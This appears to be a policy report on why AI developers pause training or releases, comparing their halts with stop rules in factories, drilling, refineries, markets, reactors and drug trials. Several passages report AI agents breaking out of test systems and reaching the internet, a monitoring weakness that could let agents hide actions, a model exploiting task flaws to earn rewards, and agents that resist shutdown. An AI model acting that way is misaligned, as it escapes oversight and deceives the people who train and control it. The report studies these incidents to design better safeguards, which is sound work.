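| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | The model's abilities | Its other models | February to June | Unclear | Part of a lead of several months |
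| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face breach | Other research and products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Delayed research and extra computing for monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | The breach and Astra's cyber abilities | Smaller runs and products | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements | Delay to later versions of Astra |
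| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Followed Claude's break-ins | Other training and products | Several weeks | Unclear | Engineers moved to security |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model reached the internet | Service to customers | 11 days | Simulated attacks and repairs | 11 days of frontier work |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended, from September 28 | Unclear | Sales of an improved model |
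| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, by its account | Smaller research projects and products | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | A later model and over 100 staff moved |
| Anthropic | Capability research with each new frontier model | Training of the model ends | Safety and security research | 14 days each time | The 14 days are over | Slower research |

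Four of the eight halts followed an incident in which a model had accessed something it shouldn't have. Two others stopped a release because of a model's capabilities or behavior. The last two followed no specific event, but they came after a summer of break-ins, official inquiries and public criticism. Incidents seem to make a halt much easier to order, probably because nobody has to argue that the danger is real.

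None of the eight took a working product away from customers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June only because the Commerce Department forced it to. The clearest exception came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the overly flattering GPT-4o update and had an older version ready to replace it.

Money is an obvious explanation for this, but not the only one. In the summer's incidents, agents broke out of research and testing systems, where they had fewer safeguards than in the products on sale, so a company concerned only with safety might also have started there. Eight cases from two companies are too few to distinguish between the two explanations, and neither company has yet found a serious danger in a best-selling model that it could fix only by withdrawing the model.

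### Were these halts cheap?

OpenAI's two training pauses look inexpensive. Together they lasted less than four weeks, and the company kept selling its products throughout. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal".

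Anthropic's six-week delay could cost more. The earlier calculation for a 14-day training pause assumed that the whole of Anthropic's revenue growth would arrive 14 days late. With a delay of 42 days, revenue at any later date would be lower by

1 − 1.467^(−42/92) ≈ 16%

For a quarter as large as the third quarter of 2026, that is about $2.7 billion. Like the earlier figure, this is an upper limit, and Anthropic still has recent models to sell. But even a fraction of that amount would be far more than the investigation cost OpenAI.

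Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because rivals are so close behind, according to WPXI. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is consistent with this, because he was estimating how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. A delay can hurt Anthropic's market position and still do little to slow AI development.

The halts are evidence that executives will accept some losses for safety, at least when they expect to resume soon. Most of these halts hurt the companies less than withdrawing a leading product would have. The delays to Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence, because each kept a stronger model from the wider public while competitors could still release theirs.

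### Could caution be good for business?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay to new training runs, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's market value.

Investors may not have been rewarding it either. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares. Amodei also wrote in his essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which it could now build faster with Claude. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, which Mynavi News linked to that passage. The same passage was good news for Anthropic's business and may have led some investors to buy its shares.

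Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic described the delay as a business risk before it sold shares and as a sign of responsibility afterwards. Its writer admits he can't prove anyone planned this. The two descriptions are also compatible, since a delay can both lower revenue and improve a company's reputation.

Amodei argues that a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers. If so, it should make some halts easier to order, particularly those a company can present as voluntary. It would help much less if the company had to admit that a product its customers relied on was dangerous, because the halt would then damage the reputation that was supposed to offset the company's losses.

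### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run, and outsiders may not know when the run begins. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had warned in June that pauses would be hard to verify, writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

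Outsiders also learned late that OpenAI's September pause had ended. The company resumed training its most capable models on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

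Both companies promised to admit outside evaluators, who could close some of these gaps. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Tech Trenches. thezvi says neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. METR also left before the training run's original start date, so it could not confirm the delay.

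The most important missing information is about halts that never happened. Companies have good reason to announce a pause but very little reason to disclose that someone asked for one and a manager refused. The June 27 advice that OpenAI's cyber test did not have to stop is public only because the company later investigated a disaster. If OpenAI and Anthropic recorded every request for a halt and let evaluators read the answers, outsiders could see how often managers refuse.

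## What makes people use stop authority in other industries?

California requires oil refineries to record any worker's recommendation to shut down a unit over a safety hazard, and state officials can ask to see the record. The rule is one of several attempts to make people more willing to stop dangerous work by giving them the right to do so and protecting them when they use it. Some industries instead remove most of the decision by setting in advance the conditions that trigger a stop, so nobody has to argue for one when those conditions occur.

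### A cord that rarely stops the line

The andon cord is a rope that runs along a Toyota assembly line, though some plants now use buttons. A worker who sees a problem, or only suspects one, pulls it. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), from a site about Toyota's methods, sets out what happens next:

1. A signboard lights up to show which station needs help.
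2. The line keeps moving toward a fixed position, where each station will have finished one complete job.
3. A team leader hurries to the station and works on the problem with the worker.
4. If they solve it before the line reaches the fixed position, the line never stops.
5. If they don't, the line stops there until they do.

Say a job takes 60 seconds and a worker pulls the cord after 20. The leader has 40 seconds to arrive and help before the line stops. If the repair takes 70 seconds from the pull, the line stops for 30. Everyone else has finished a job by then, so restarting is simple. Toyota also leaves buffers between sections of the line, so the other sections can keep working during a short stop, according to Lean Blog (2024).

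A Toyota worker who pulls the cord over nothing wastes a few seconds of a leader's time. If a missed defect is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, then by the formula for needless and missed halts, the worker should pull whenever the chance of a defect is above 1/101, or about 1%. Toyota tells workers to pull when in doubt, which is roughly the same advice.

Toyota keeps team leaders free so that someone comes when a worker pulls the cord. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that team leaders don't spend every second making parts, and that they look into the causes of earlier calls when nobody needs them. In contrast, when passengers on a London Underground train pulled the alarm in a smoke-filled carriage in 2013, it worked as designed, but Perez notes that nobody told them it had worked. About thirteen climbed out onto the track.

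There is little good data on how often workers pull the andon cord. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) describes a plant visit with frequent calls for help and one line stop, and warns that this is not a general rate. In an often-repeated anecdote, workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week and workers at a Ford plant pulled theirs twice. The anecdote doesn't show whether the two plants counted the same thing.

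### The same workers under different managers

The best evidence that workers' use of the cord depends on management comes from Fremont, California. General Motors closed its plant there in 1982, after years of strikes, poor quality and heavy absenteeism. Two years later Toyota and GM reopened it as a joint venture called NUMMI. Toyota ran the factory, and most of the first workers had worked there under GM and still belonged to the same union.

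In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), the management scholar Paul Adler reported that by the end of 1986 NUMMI was more than twice as productive as the old plant. Absenteeism had fallen from at least 20% to 3 or 4%. When sales dropped in 1988, NUMMI laid nobody off and put spare workers into training, which gave people some reason to believe that slowing production would not cost them their jobs.

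The comparison is imperfect because NUMMI did not rehire everyone, and two years of unemployment may have made those who returned more eager to keep their jobs. The cord was also one of many changes, so nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

GM then tried the same methods at other plants, including one in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, with much less success. Former employees recalled managers who earned bonuses based on how many cars left the line and disliked letting workers stop it. Unlike the workers at Fremont, those at Van Nuys had not lost their jobs, and many saw Toyota's team system as a threat to seniority. GM closed the Van Nuys plant in 1992. Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* argues that the cord is easy to copy but is little use without the habits around it. That is plausible, but the evidence from GM is mostly memories.

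### What the Deepwater Horizon crew could have done

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and the well leaked for 87 days. Everyone on board had the right to stop the job. According to the official Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), three companies had their own policies:

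- BP, which was in charge of the well, held everyone working for it responsible for their own safety and that of the people around them. One of its executives testified that any employee could stop a job at any point.
- Transocean, which owned the rig, gave each employee an "obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident".
- Halliburton, which cemented the well, asked all its employees to report hazards so that they could break the chain of events leading to an accident.

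Every witness who testified knew about stop-work authority. Nobody used it that day.

The main reason seems to be that the crew did not recognise the danger. They had finished drilling and were sealing the well so the rig could leave. To check the cement, they lowered the pressure in the well and watched for oil or gas pushing in. One pipe into the well showed pressure and another did not, which should have warned them of a problem with the cement or the test. The crew discussed it, tested again on the second pipe and put the difference down to a "bladder effect", a theory that investigators later rejected. At about 7:45 p.m., after 30 minutes without flow, they decided the cement was sound.

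It had already failed. The crew missed further signs until 9:42, when the well was blowing drilling mud onto the rig floor. By then a right to stop work was of little use, and the explosions followed within minutes.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone on board the Deepwater Horizon had identified a risk that would justify shutting down. BP had not told Transocean about several decisions that made the work more dangerous. An audit a month before the blowout had praised the crew's trust in one another but warned that rig workers "don't always know what they don't know". Similarly, most pilots who land from unstable approaches think the situation is manageable.

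The crew also worked under financial pressure. The rig was six weeks behind schedule at the well, and such a rig could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*. BP was $58 million over its original budget, EHS Today (2011) reports. Cost-related items determined 60% of the bonuses for Transocean's rig employees, and safety only 20%. The financial pressure may have made a reassuring explanation of the test more attractive, but investigators did not identify anyone who saw the danger and kept quiet to save money.

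### When workers see the danger and fear for their jobs

In November 2012, an explosion during welding killed three workers on an oil platform owned by Black Elk Energy. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), federal investigators found that fear of losing their jobs had kept the workers from stopping the work. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, who are often easier to replace than a company's own staff.

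By then regulators were turning the voluntary policies of 2010 into a federal requirement. The board thought the resulting rule was weak. It applies to imminent danger, although the loss of an important safeguard may be reason enough to stop. It also makes stopping a worker's responsibility, so managers can blame someone who fails to do it. The board compared it with the law in Britain and Norway:

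| | United States | Britain | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a stop? | Any worker | Two elected safety representatives, by alerting the manager, who must tell the regulator | An elected safety representative |
| Can workers be blamed? | Possibly, for failing to stop | The law gives representatives no duty to act | The representative isn't liable for losses from a stop |
| Who decides on restarting? | A person chosen by management | The regulator, if it has prohibited the work | The labour inspectorate |

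The board recommended that American workers also elect representatives who could issue an enforceable stop-work order, according to the workplace-safety blog Confined Space. An order from a representative would protect a nervous contractor better than a promise from the employer. The comparison with British and Norwegian workers covers what they are allowed to do and doesn't show that they stop dangerous jobs more often.

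### California's refinery rule

In August 2012 a corroded pipe leaked and caught fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The smoke led 15,000 residents to seek medical treatment, according to the United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*. Chevron's own experts had recommended action against this kind of corrosion in five reports, but managers did not carry out the recommendations, according to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency.

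Chevron's workers had stop-work authority before the fire. The Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that some of them had suggested shutting the unit down while it was leaking, but they left the decision to the managers present, and nobody formally invoked the authority.

California's new rule for refineries took effect in October 2017. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations divides the authority according to what each person can safely do:

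- Any employee, including a contractor's, can refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury.
- Any employee can recommend shutting down all or part of a process because of a safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit can order the shutdown.

Giving everyone in a refinery a stop button would be dangerous. Perez explains that heat and pressure can cause an explosion or a toxic release if someone stops the process in the wrong order. The rule lets a worker who isn't trained to shut down the process start the decision to stop it, and it lets the operator act without asking a manager.

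It also deals with problems that stop-work policies often ignore. The company must record each recommendation and each shutdown. Before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, it must carry out a safety review that includes an operating employee. At least every five years, it must also check that its bonuses do not discourage people from reporting hazards. An operator or manager can still ignore a recommendation, but the written record makes it harder to deny receiving it.

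Nobody appears to have published a count of these recommendations, so it is unclear whether the rule has changed what workers do. The union reports that the state has fined refiners for leaving workers out of safety planning, which shows that some companies resisted even a duty to consult them.

Around 2010 the RAD Group, an American consulting firm, asked more than 2,500 employees in several industries about unsafe acts and conditions they had seen at work, and they said they had intervened in about two out of five. This is a rough estimate, because the firm sells training in how to intervene and people may remember the times they spoke up better than the times they didn't. The survey also covered everyday hazards such as missing safety glasses, where speaking up is far less disruptive than shutting down a refinery.

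### Halting the stock market

US stock exchanges do not wait for anyone to recommend a halt. After the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, they adopted circuit breakers, which suspend trading across the whole market after a large fall. The current version compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close. If it closed at 4,000, the limits would be:

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
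|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3,720 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 3,480 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 3,200 | Trading ends for the day |

The 15-minute halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes at 4.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the US stock market fell by 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped automatically each time. No official had to decide whether the panic was serious enough to justify a halt, and nobody could blame a particular person for it.

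The halts did not end the falls, and the index finished down 9.5% on March 12 and 12% on March 16. Halts are meant to give traders time to check prices and find buyers, and their success at this is hard to measure. A working group from the exchanges and financial firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. It found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell before the limit, a rush that critics had feared. Many of the group's members ran the system they were judging, so its findings are useful evidence but not independent.

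China's experience shows how much a trading halt depends on where its limits are set. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. Because the limits were so close together, investors had reason to sell when trading resumed after the first halt, before the market closed for the day. The market hit both limits on January 4 and again on January 7, when it was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

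### Nuclear licences with a clock

A US nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which state what equipment must work and which measurements must stay within limits while the reactor runs. If the reactor doesn't meet a specification, the operators have a fixed time to correct the problem or shut the reactor down.

Many nuclear plants have two emergency diesel generators to power the cooling pumps if the grid fails. Under the standard specifications, operators have 72 hours to repair one that breaks. If they miss that deadline, they must stop the nuclear reaction within 6 hours of it and reach a cold shutdown within 36 hours of it. If the specifications give no instructions for a problem, the operators must begin preparing to shut down within an hour and reach a cold shutdown within 37 hours.

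A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, so its owner has a good reason to delay a required shutdown. Doing so violates the reactor's licence. The owner can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for permission to run a little longer, but must explain why that is safe.

The limits work only if someone checks the equipment. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the metal boundary that holds in the reactor's cooling water. The plant was breaking this rule long before workers found the hole in the reactor lid in 2002, but nobody had inspected the lid well enough to know. The commission therefore had to fall back on officials' judgement when deciding whether to force an inspection.

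### Stopping rules in clinical trials

In large trials of new drugs, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results during the trial. Its members are mostly doctors and statisticians with no financial interest in the drug. The company's staff and the patients' doctors normally don't see which treatment is doing better, so the early results can't influence them. Before the data arrive, the researchers agree on stopping boundaries, which are results that would justify ending the trial early.

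Suppose 10% of patients with a disease have a serious complication anyway, and researchers fear that a new drug could raise this to 40%. They decide to check after ten patients have taken it. If the true rate is p, the chance that exactly k of the ten have the complication is

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from ten. Adding up the results for different boundaries gives:

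| Stop if this many patients have the complication | Chance of a needless halt (true rate 10%) | Chance of missing the danger at this check (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 38.2% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 63.3% |

No boundary prevents both missed dangers and false alarms. Researchers might stop a trial at three complications if the disease is mild, but wait for four if patients would otherwise die. They need to choose the number before the trial, because a company that has already seen three complications will find reasons to prefer four. Checking again later catches some missed dangers but adds chances for a false alarm, so statisticians who plan several checks usually demand stronger evidence at each one.

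Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, shows that such a rule can stop a very expensive project. The company had spent about $800 million on the drug and had just told investors how promising it was. By the end of November 2006, 82 of the roughly 7,500 patients taking torcetrapib with an older drug had died, compared with 51 in a group of about the same size taking the older drug alone. If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time, which was below the agreed boundary of 1%. The monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug within days. Its shares fell by about 11%.

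Pfizer made the final decision, as sponsors normally do, but it could hardly refuse to stop. Independent experts had told it that the drug was probably killing people, and continuing would have exposed it to lawsuits and public disgrace. A drawback of early stopping is that trials ended because a drug seems to work tend to exaggerate its benefits, since researchers are more likely to stop when chance has made the results look better.

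### What the successful examples have in common

People often credit successful stop rules with the same four features, but the examples here do not all have them:

| | Measurable trigger | Short, reversible stop | No penalty for a mistaken stop | Someone independent of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon cord | No, suspicion is enough | Yes | Yes, at Toyota | No |
| Circuit breakers | Yes | Yes | Yes, since nobody chooses to stop | Partly, since a regulator approves the rule |
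| Nuclear licences | Yes | Reversible, but can take days | Yes, for operators who follow the licence | Yes, the regulator |
| Trial monitoring | Yes, together with judgement | Often permanent | Largely, for the committee | Yes, the committee |

Protection from blame is the only feature that appears in every row. The others seem to matter most when stopping is expensive. Toyota can let a worker stop the line on a suspicion because a mistaken stop delays production by only seconds. Closing a reactor or abandoning a drug costs far more, so regulators and researchers set the limit for stopping beforehand and give someone outside the business a say in the decision.

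The quality of the evidence varies by industry. Exchanges publish every market halt, and reactor owners must report each shutdown that their specifications require. The case for the andon cord rests largely on plant visits and recollections. Most of what researchers know about stop-work authority comes from accident investigations, which leave out the times when a worker stopped a job and no one was hurt. No study appears to have randomly assigned different stop rules to similar workplaces, so it is hard to separate the effect of a rule from that of good management.

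The Deepwater Horizon crew had the right to stop work but lacked a clear trigger for using it. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement found that BP had not sent the rig complete, final instructions for the pressure test in good time, so the crew had to decide for themselves what an odd reading meant. If the instructions had told them to stop whenever they could not account for pressure in either pipe, they might still have accepted the "bladder effect" as an explanation. An instruction to stop at any pressure above a stated number would have been much harder to explain away.

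## Which halt rules and protections could work for AI developers?

An AI developer can decide before a test which result will halt a project, just as a drilling company sets a pressure limit. That would help most with doubt about whether to halt and fear of blame for halting. Lost revenue, competition from rivals and political pressure need other remedies, many of which have not been put into practice.

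### Halt rules tied to test results

A halt rule agreed in advance specifies a test result and who must stop work when it appears. Halting is then part of that person's job, and anyone who lets the work continue has to explain why.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains such a rule but leaves the company considerable discretion. In it, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls. Development continued, as Perez notes. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, so it may not have broken its promise. But a company most needs a halt rule while it is still unsure of a model's risk level, and a rule that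 applies only after confirmation doesn't help then.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to settle more of this. In June he called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals would also make developers assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, Mynavi News reports. Authorities could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A company would find a legal threshold harder to reinterpret than its own, but legislators might be slow to correct it if the tests proved poor.

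### Outside evaluators

How well a halt rule works depends on the people who run the test and report the result. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already hold back a release, but its part-time members rely on the company for information. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but for another organisation, could give such a committee some of the independent information it lacks.

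Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

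Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's access makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning, and a director who wants a halt can cite an outsider's findings. METR could also report halts that the company doesn't disclose. Anthropic disclosed only in August that it had undone part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its tasks to earn rewards. In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KTVU. This early result is encouraging because a company might prefer to keep such a figure from regulators, though investors may have liked it.

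The published terms let METR speak but give it no power to stop anything. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, and Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

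A developer could go further and let its evaluator order a short pause, perhaps of three days, that only the board's safety committee could lift. An evaluator that the company can replace might rarely use that power, so a government should license evaluators and protect their access. Connecticut's scheme will be much weaker. From 2027 to 2030 the state will approve up to five organisations to check AI models against safety standards, but developers don't have to take part and the organisations can't demand access.

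### Legal protection and contract terms

Delaware law already protects directors who halt a product after proper thought. A statute could extend this protection to anyone who orders a halt in good faith, so that they would not face claims for the resulting losses. Norway protects safety representatives on oil platforms in a similar way. Perez's reform plan includes no such protection. Amodei wants to keep existing liability, so a company that had followed every safety rule would still pay for harm caused by its carelessness. The statute would be compatible with this if it covered only losses from the halt, and not harm from the model or misleading statements to investors.

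The shield would change few court cases, but it might reassure directors who wrongly believe that the law forbids an expensive halt.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that customer contracts explicitly allow developers to impose restrictions and shutdowns. A fuller clause than the usual one would also name a fallback model and set the refund in advance, so the developer would know roughly what it owed before it stopped. Customers could still leave, even if the contract prevented them from suing.

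Cloud contracts are harder to change. A clause postponing Anthropic's computing payments during a 14-day halt would defer about $2.7 billion. Anthropic has enough cash to manage without the clause, but a smaller developer might not. Suppliers would charge for it and would have a new reason to oppose a halt, since they now get paid on time whether or not a developer halts. A developer short of cash might call an ordinary delay a safety halt, so the clause should apply only if an outside evaluator confirms the reason.

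### Pay and protection for employees

Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of the developer's shares and will receive a $50,000 bonus when a model is released. If the company pays the bonus on the original date despite a halt, the engineer has one less reason to object to the halt. But if the halt lowers the share price by 5%, the engineer still loses $150,000.

Changing bonuses is therefore worthwhile, but staff will still have a financial interest in a release. California's refinery rule, which makes companies check whether bonuses discourage people from reporting hazards, is a reasonable model. It is unclear whether any frontier developer protects pay in this way. The protection should cover only halts made under a published rule. Otherwise it would also reward staff whose projects were simply late.

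Laws on whistleblowing have advanced further. California's SB 53 and a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 forbid frontier developers from punishing an employee responsible for safety who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to a superior, the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update anyone who uses it and report to officers and directors every quarter, according to Perez. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable protection.

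The quarterly reports could matter in court, because directors could hardly deny knowing about a warning that appeared in one. But three months is far too long to wait in an emergency. At OpenAI, only about two weeks passed between the staff's advice on the suspicious cyber test and the attack on Hugging Face. The laws may also not protect an engineer who notices something alarming but isn't responsible for safety. And they protect people only for reporting a danger, not for stopping the work themselves.

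### Rehearsed shutdowns

An employee with permission to stop an AI agent may still not know how. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt one, usually under the control of different companies:

- the model that produces its instructions;
- the connections to the tools and services it uses;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
- the servers that run the model;
- the chips in those servers;
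- the electricity supply.

Stopping an agent at only one of these places can leave work running elsewhere. If the developer switches off the model, other computers may still carry out instructions the agent has already sent. Cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need. Perez would require whoever controls each place to maintain a way to stop the agent there and to use it when ordered, under a joint plan agreed before the agent goes into service. That would directly address diffusion of responsibility, because each company would know its task. No law in his survey covers the servers, chips or electricity supply.

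A rehearsal would show whether such a plan works. The developer might find that it can stop the model in two minutes, but that a customer's server keeps placing the agent's queued orders for another forty. Microsoft already asks its developers, in an internal standard from 2022, to state how long a switched-off feature takes to stop working everywhere, and a rehearsal could check their answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe caused by their agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, but that is different from practising a shutdown. Drills also have limits, because staff may come to treat them as a formality and a friendly test can't fully imitate an agent that resists. Voluntary cooperation is fragile too. One participant in the joint effort by companies to fight the Conficker computer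 worm in 2008 and 2009 recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Because some halts will come too late, Perez also wants a delay before certain agent actions become final. For example, a bank could hold a large transfer for a few hours, so that halting the agent in that time would also stop the transfer.

### Permission to halt together

The antitrust waiver that Amodei wants would remove a legal obstacle to halting together, but a company that wanted to race could still refuse to join.

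The US Defense Production Act offers a partial model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that federal officials have approved and supervise. In 2020 the government used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Because those suppliers aimed to increase supply, officials might struggle to use the same law for an agreement to stop work.

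A new, narrow antitrust exemption could let developers share the results of dangerous-capability tests and halt similar models after one fails. A government observer would be present, the companies could not discuss prices, and the exemption would have an end date. The largest companies might still choose tests that their smaller rivals would fail, so the observer would need enough expertise to notice.

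### A public emergency power

Perez proposes a federal power to interrupt AI agents when serious harm is imminent. Officials could direct an order at cloud companies and other suppliers as well as the developer. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit the disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless officials showed afresh that it was necessary;
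- state the conditions for restarting and who could certify them.

Affected companies would get a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act offers review but sets no time limit and no conditions for restarting. Perez's rules would have given Anthropic the reasons and restart conditions it lacked in June 2026. Clear reasons would also protect an official from accusations of punishing a company for its politics.

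Perez's plan doesn't include compensation, but compensating developers for halt orders that prove needless would reduce their opposition. An agency that had to pay from its own budget would be more reluctant to order a halt, so the money should come from a fund. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $680 million a year, roughly a quarter of the sales Anthropic would lose by withdrawing all its products for two weeks. The fund would therefore need several contributors or have to cover only part of a loss.

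Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, although Stanton (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coldly. Some legislators want much more than a power to interrupt. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under a ban, officials would not have to justify each halt, but someone would still have to decide which models were too powerful.

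### Matching remedies to deterrents

| What deters a halt | Remedy | In use for AI? | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales and fixed bills | Suspension clauses, postponed cloud payments, compensation | Suspension clauses only | Customers who leave and a lower share price |
| Rivals | Antitrust exemption, or a law binding every developer | No | Foreign developers |
| Blame for a needless halt | Pre-agreed rule and a named officer | Partly, at OpenAI | Dangers nobody thought to measure |
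| Fear of lawsuits | Shield for good-faith halts | No, but company law protects directors | Claims over earlier statements to investors |
| Shared responsibility | Joint stopping plan and drills | No law requires a joint plan | Agents that resist |
| Politics | Published reasons, time limits and review | Partly, in Europe | Hostility from a president |
| Staff who oppose a halt | Bonuses that don't depend on the release date | Unclear | Their shares |
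| Warnings that never reach the top | Whistleblower laws and embedded evaluators | Yes | Neither can order a halt |

The remedies for blame and silence are the easiest to adopt because a company can put most of them in place alone. Remedies for lost revenue and competition need suppliers, rivals or legislators to agree. A developer that wants to act now should therefore start with halts that cost little, such as short pauses in training.

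### One rule in full

Larkfield, an imaginary developer, is training a new model. It fears that the model will break out of test environments as OpenAI's agents did, and its board adopts this rule before training begins:

| Part of the rule | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model breaks out in 5 or more of 200 test tasks |
| Measurement | Weekly, on a sealed network with a simulated internet. An outside evaluator writes the tasks and receives the results when Larkfield does |
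| Who must act | The safety officer on duty, or a named deputy |
| Time limit | One hour, after which software suspends the run |
| What stops | The training run, and staff use of the model with tools or network access. Products on sale continue |
| Length | 48 hours, during which the evaluator repeats the test with 200 new tasks |
| Who may lift it | The officer, if the second result is below 5. Otherwise the board's safety committee, after a repair and two passes confirmed by the evaluator |
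| If the board disagrees | Two-thirds of directors can overrule the committee. They must publish their reasons and wait seven days before restarting |

Larkfield regards a model that breaks out in 1% of tasks as manageable and one that breaks out in 5% as dangerous. If the tasks are independent, the formula used earlier for drug trials gives the chance of each kind of mistake:

| Halt at | Needless halt (true rate 1%) | Missed danger (true rate 5%) |
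|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 6 or more | 1.6% | 6.2% |

With a 5.2% chance of a needless halt on each weekly test, the chance of at least one over ten weeks is 1 − 0.948^10, or about 41%, so the first halt lasts only two days. A manageable model would have to fail twice in a row to cause a longer halt, and the chance of that over ten weeks is under 3%. Requiring two failures also gives a dangerous model about a 5% chance of passing one of the two tests and avoiding the longer halt that week. Real tasks resemble one another, so the true error rates would be somewhat different. Even for a company of Anthropic's size, stopping all training for two days would idle computing worth about $140 million at most.

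Suppose the test shows seven break-outs at 2 p.m. on a Monday. The officer suspends the run before 3 p.m., and staff copy the logs to a place the model can't reach. On Wednesday the second test shows six. Engineers then have to find the fault, and the halt has no fixed end.

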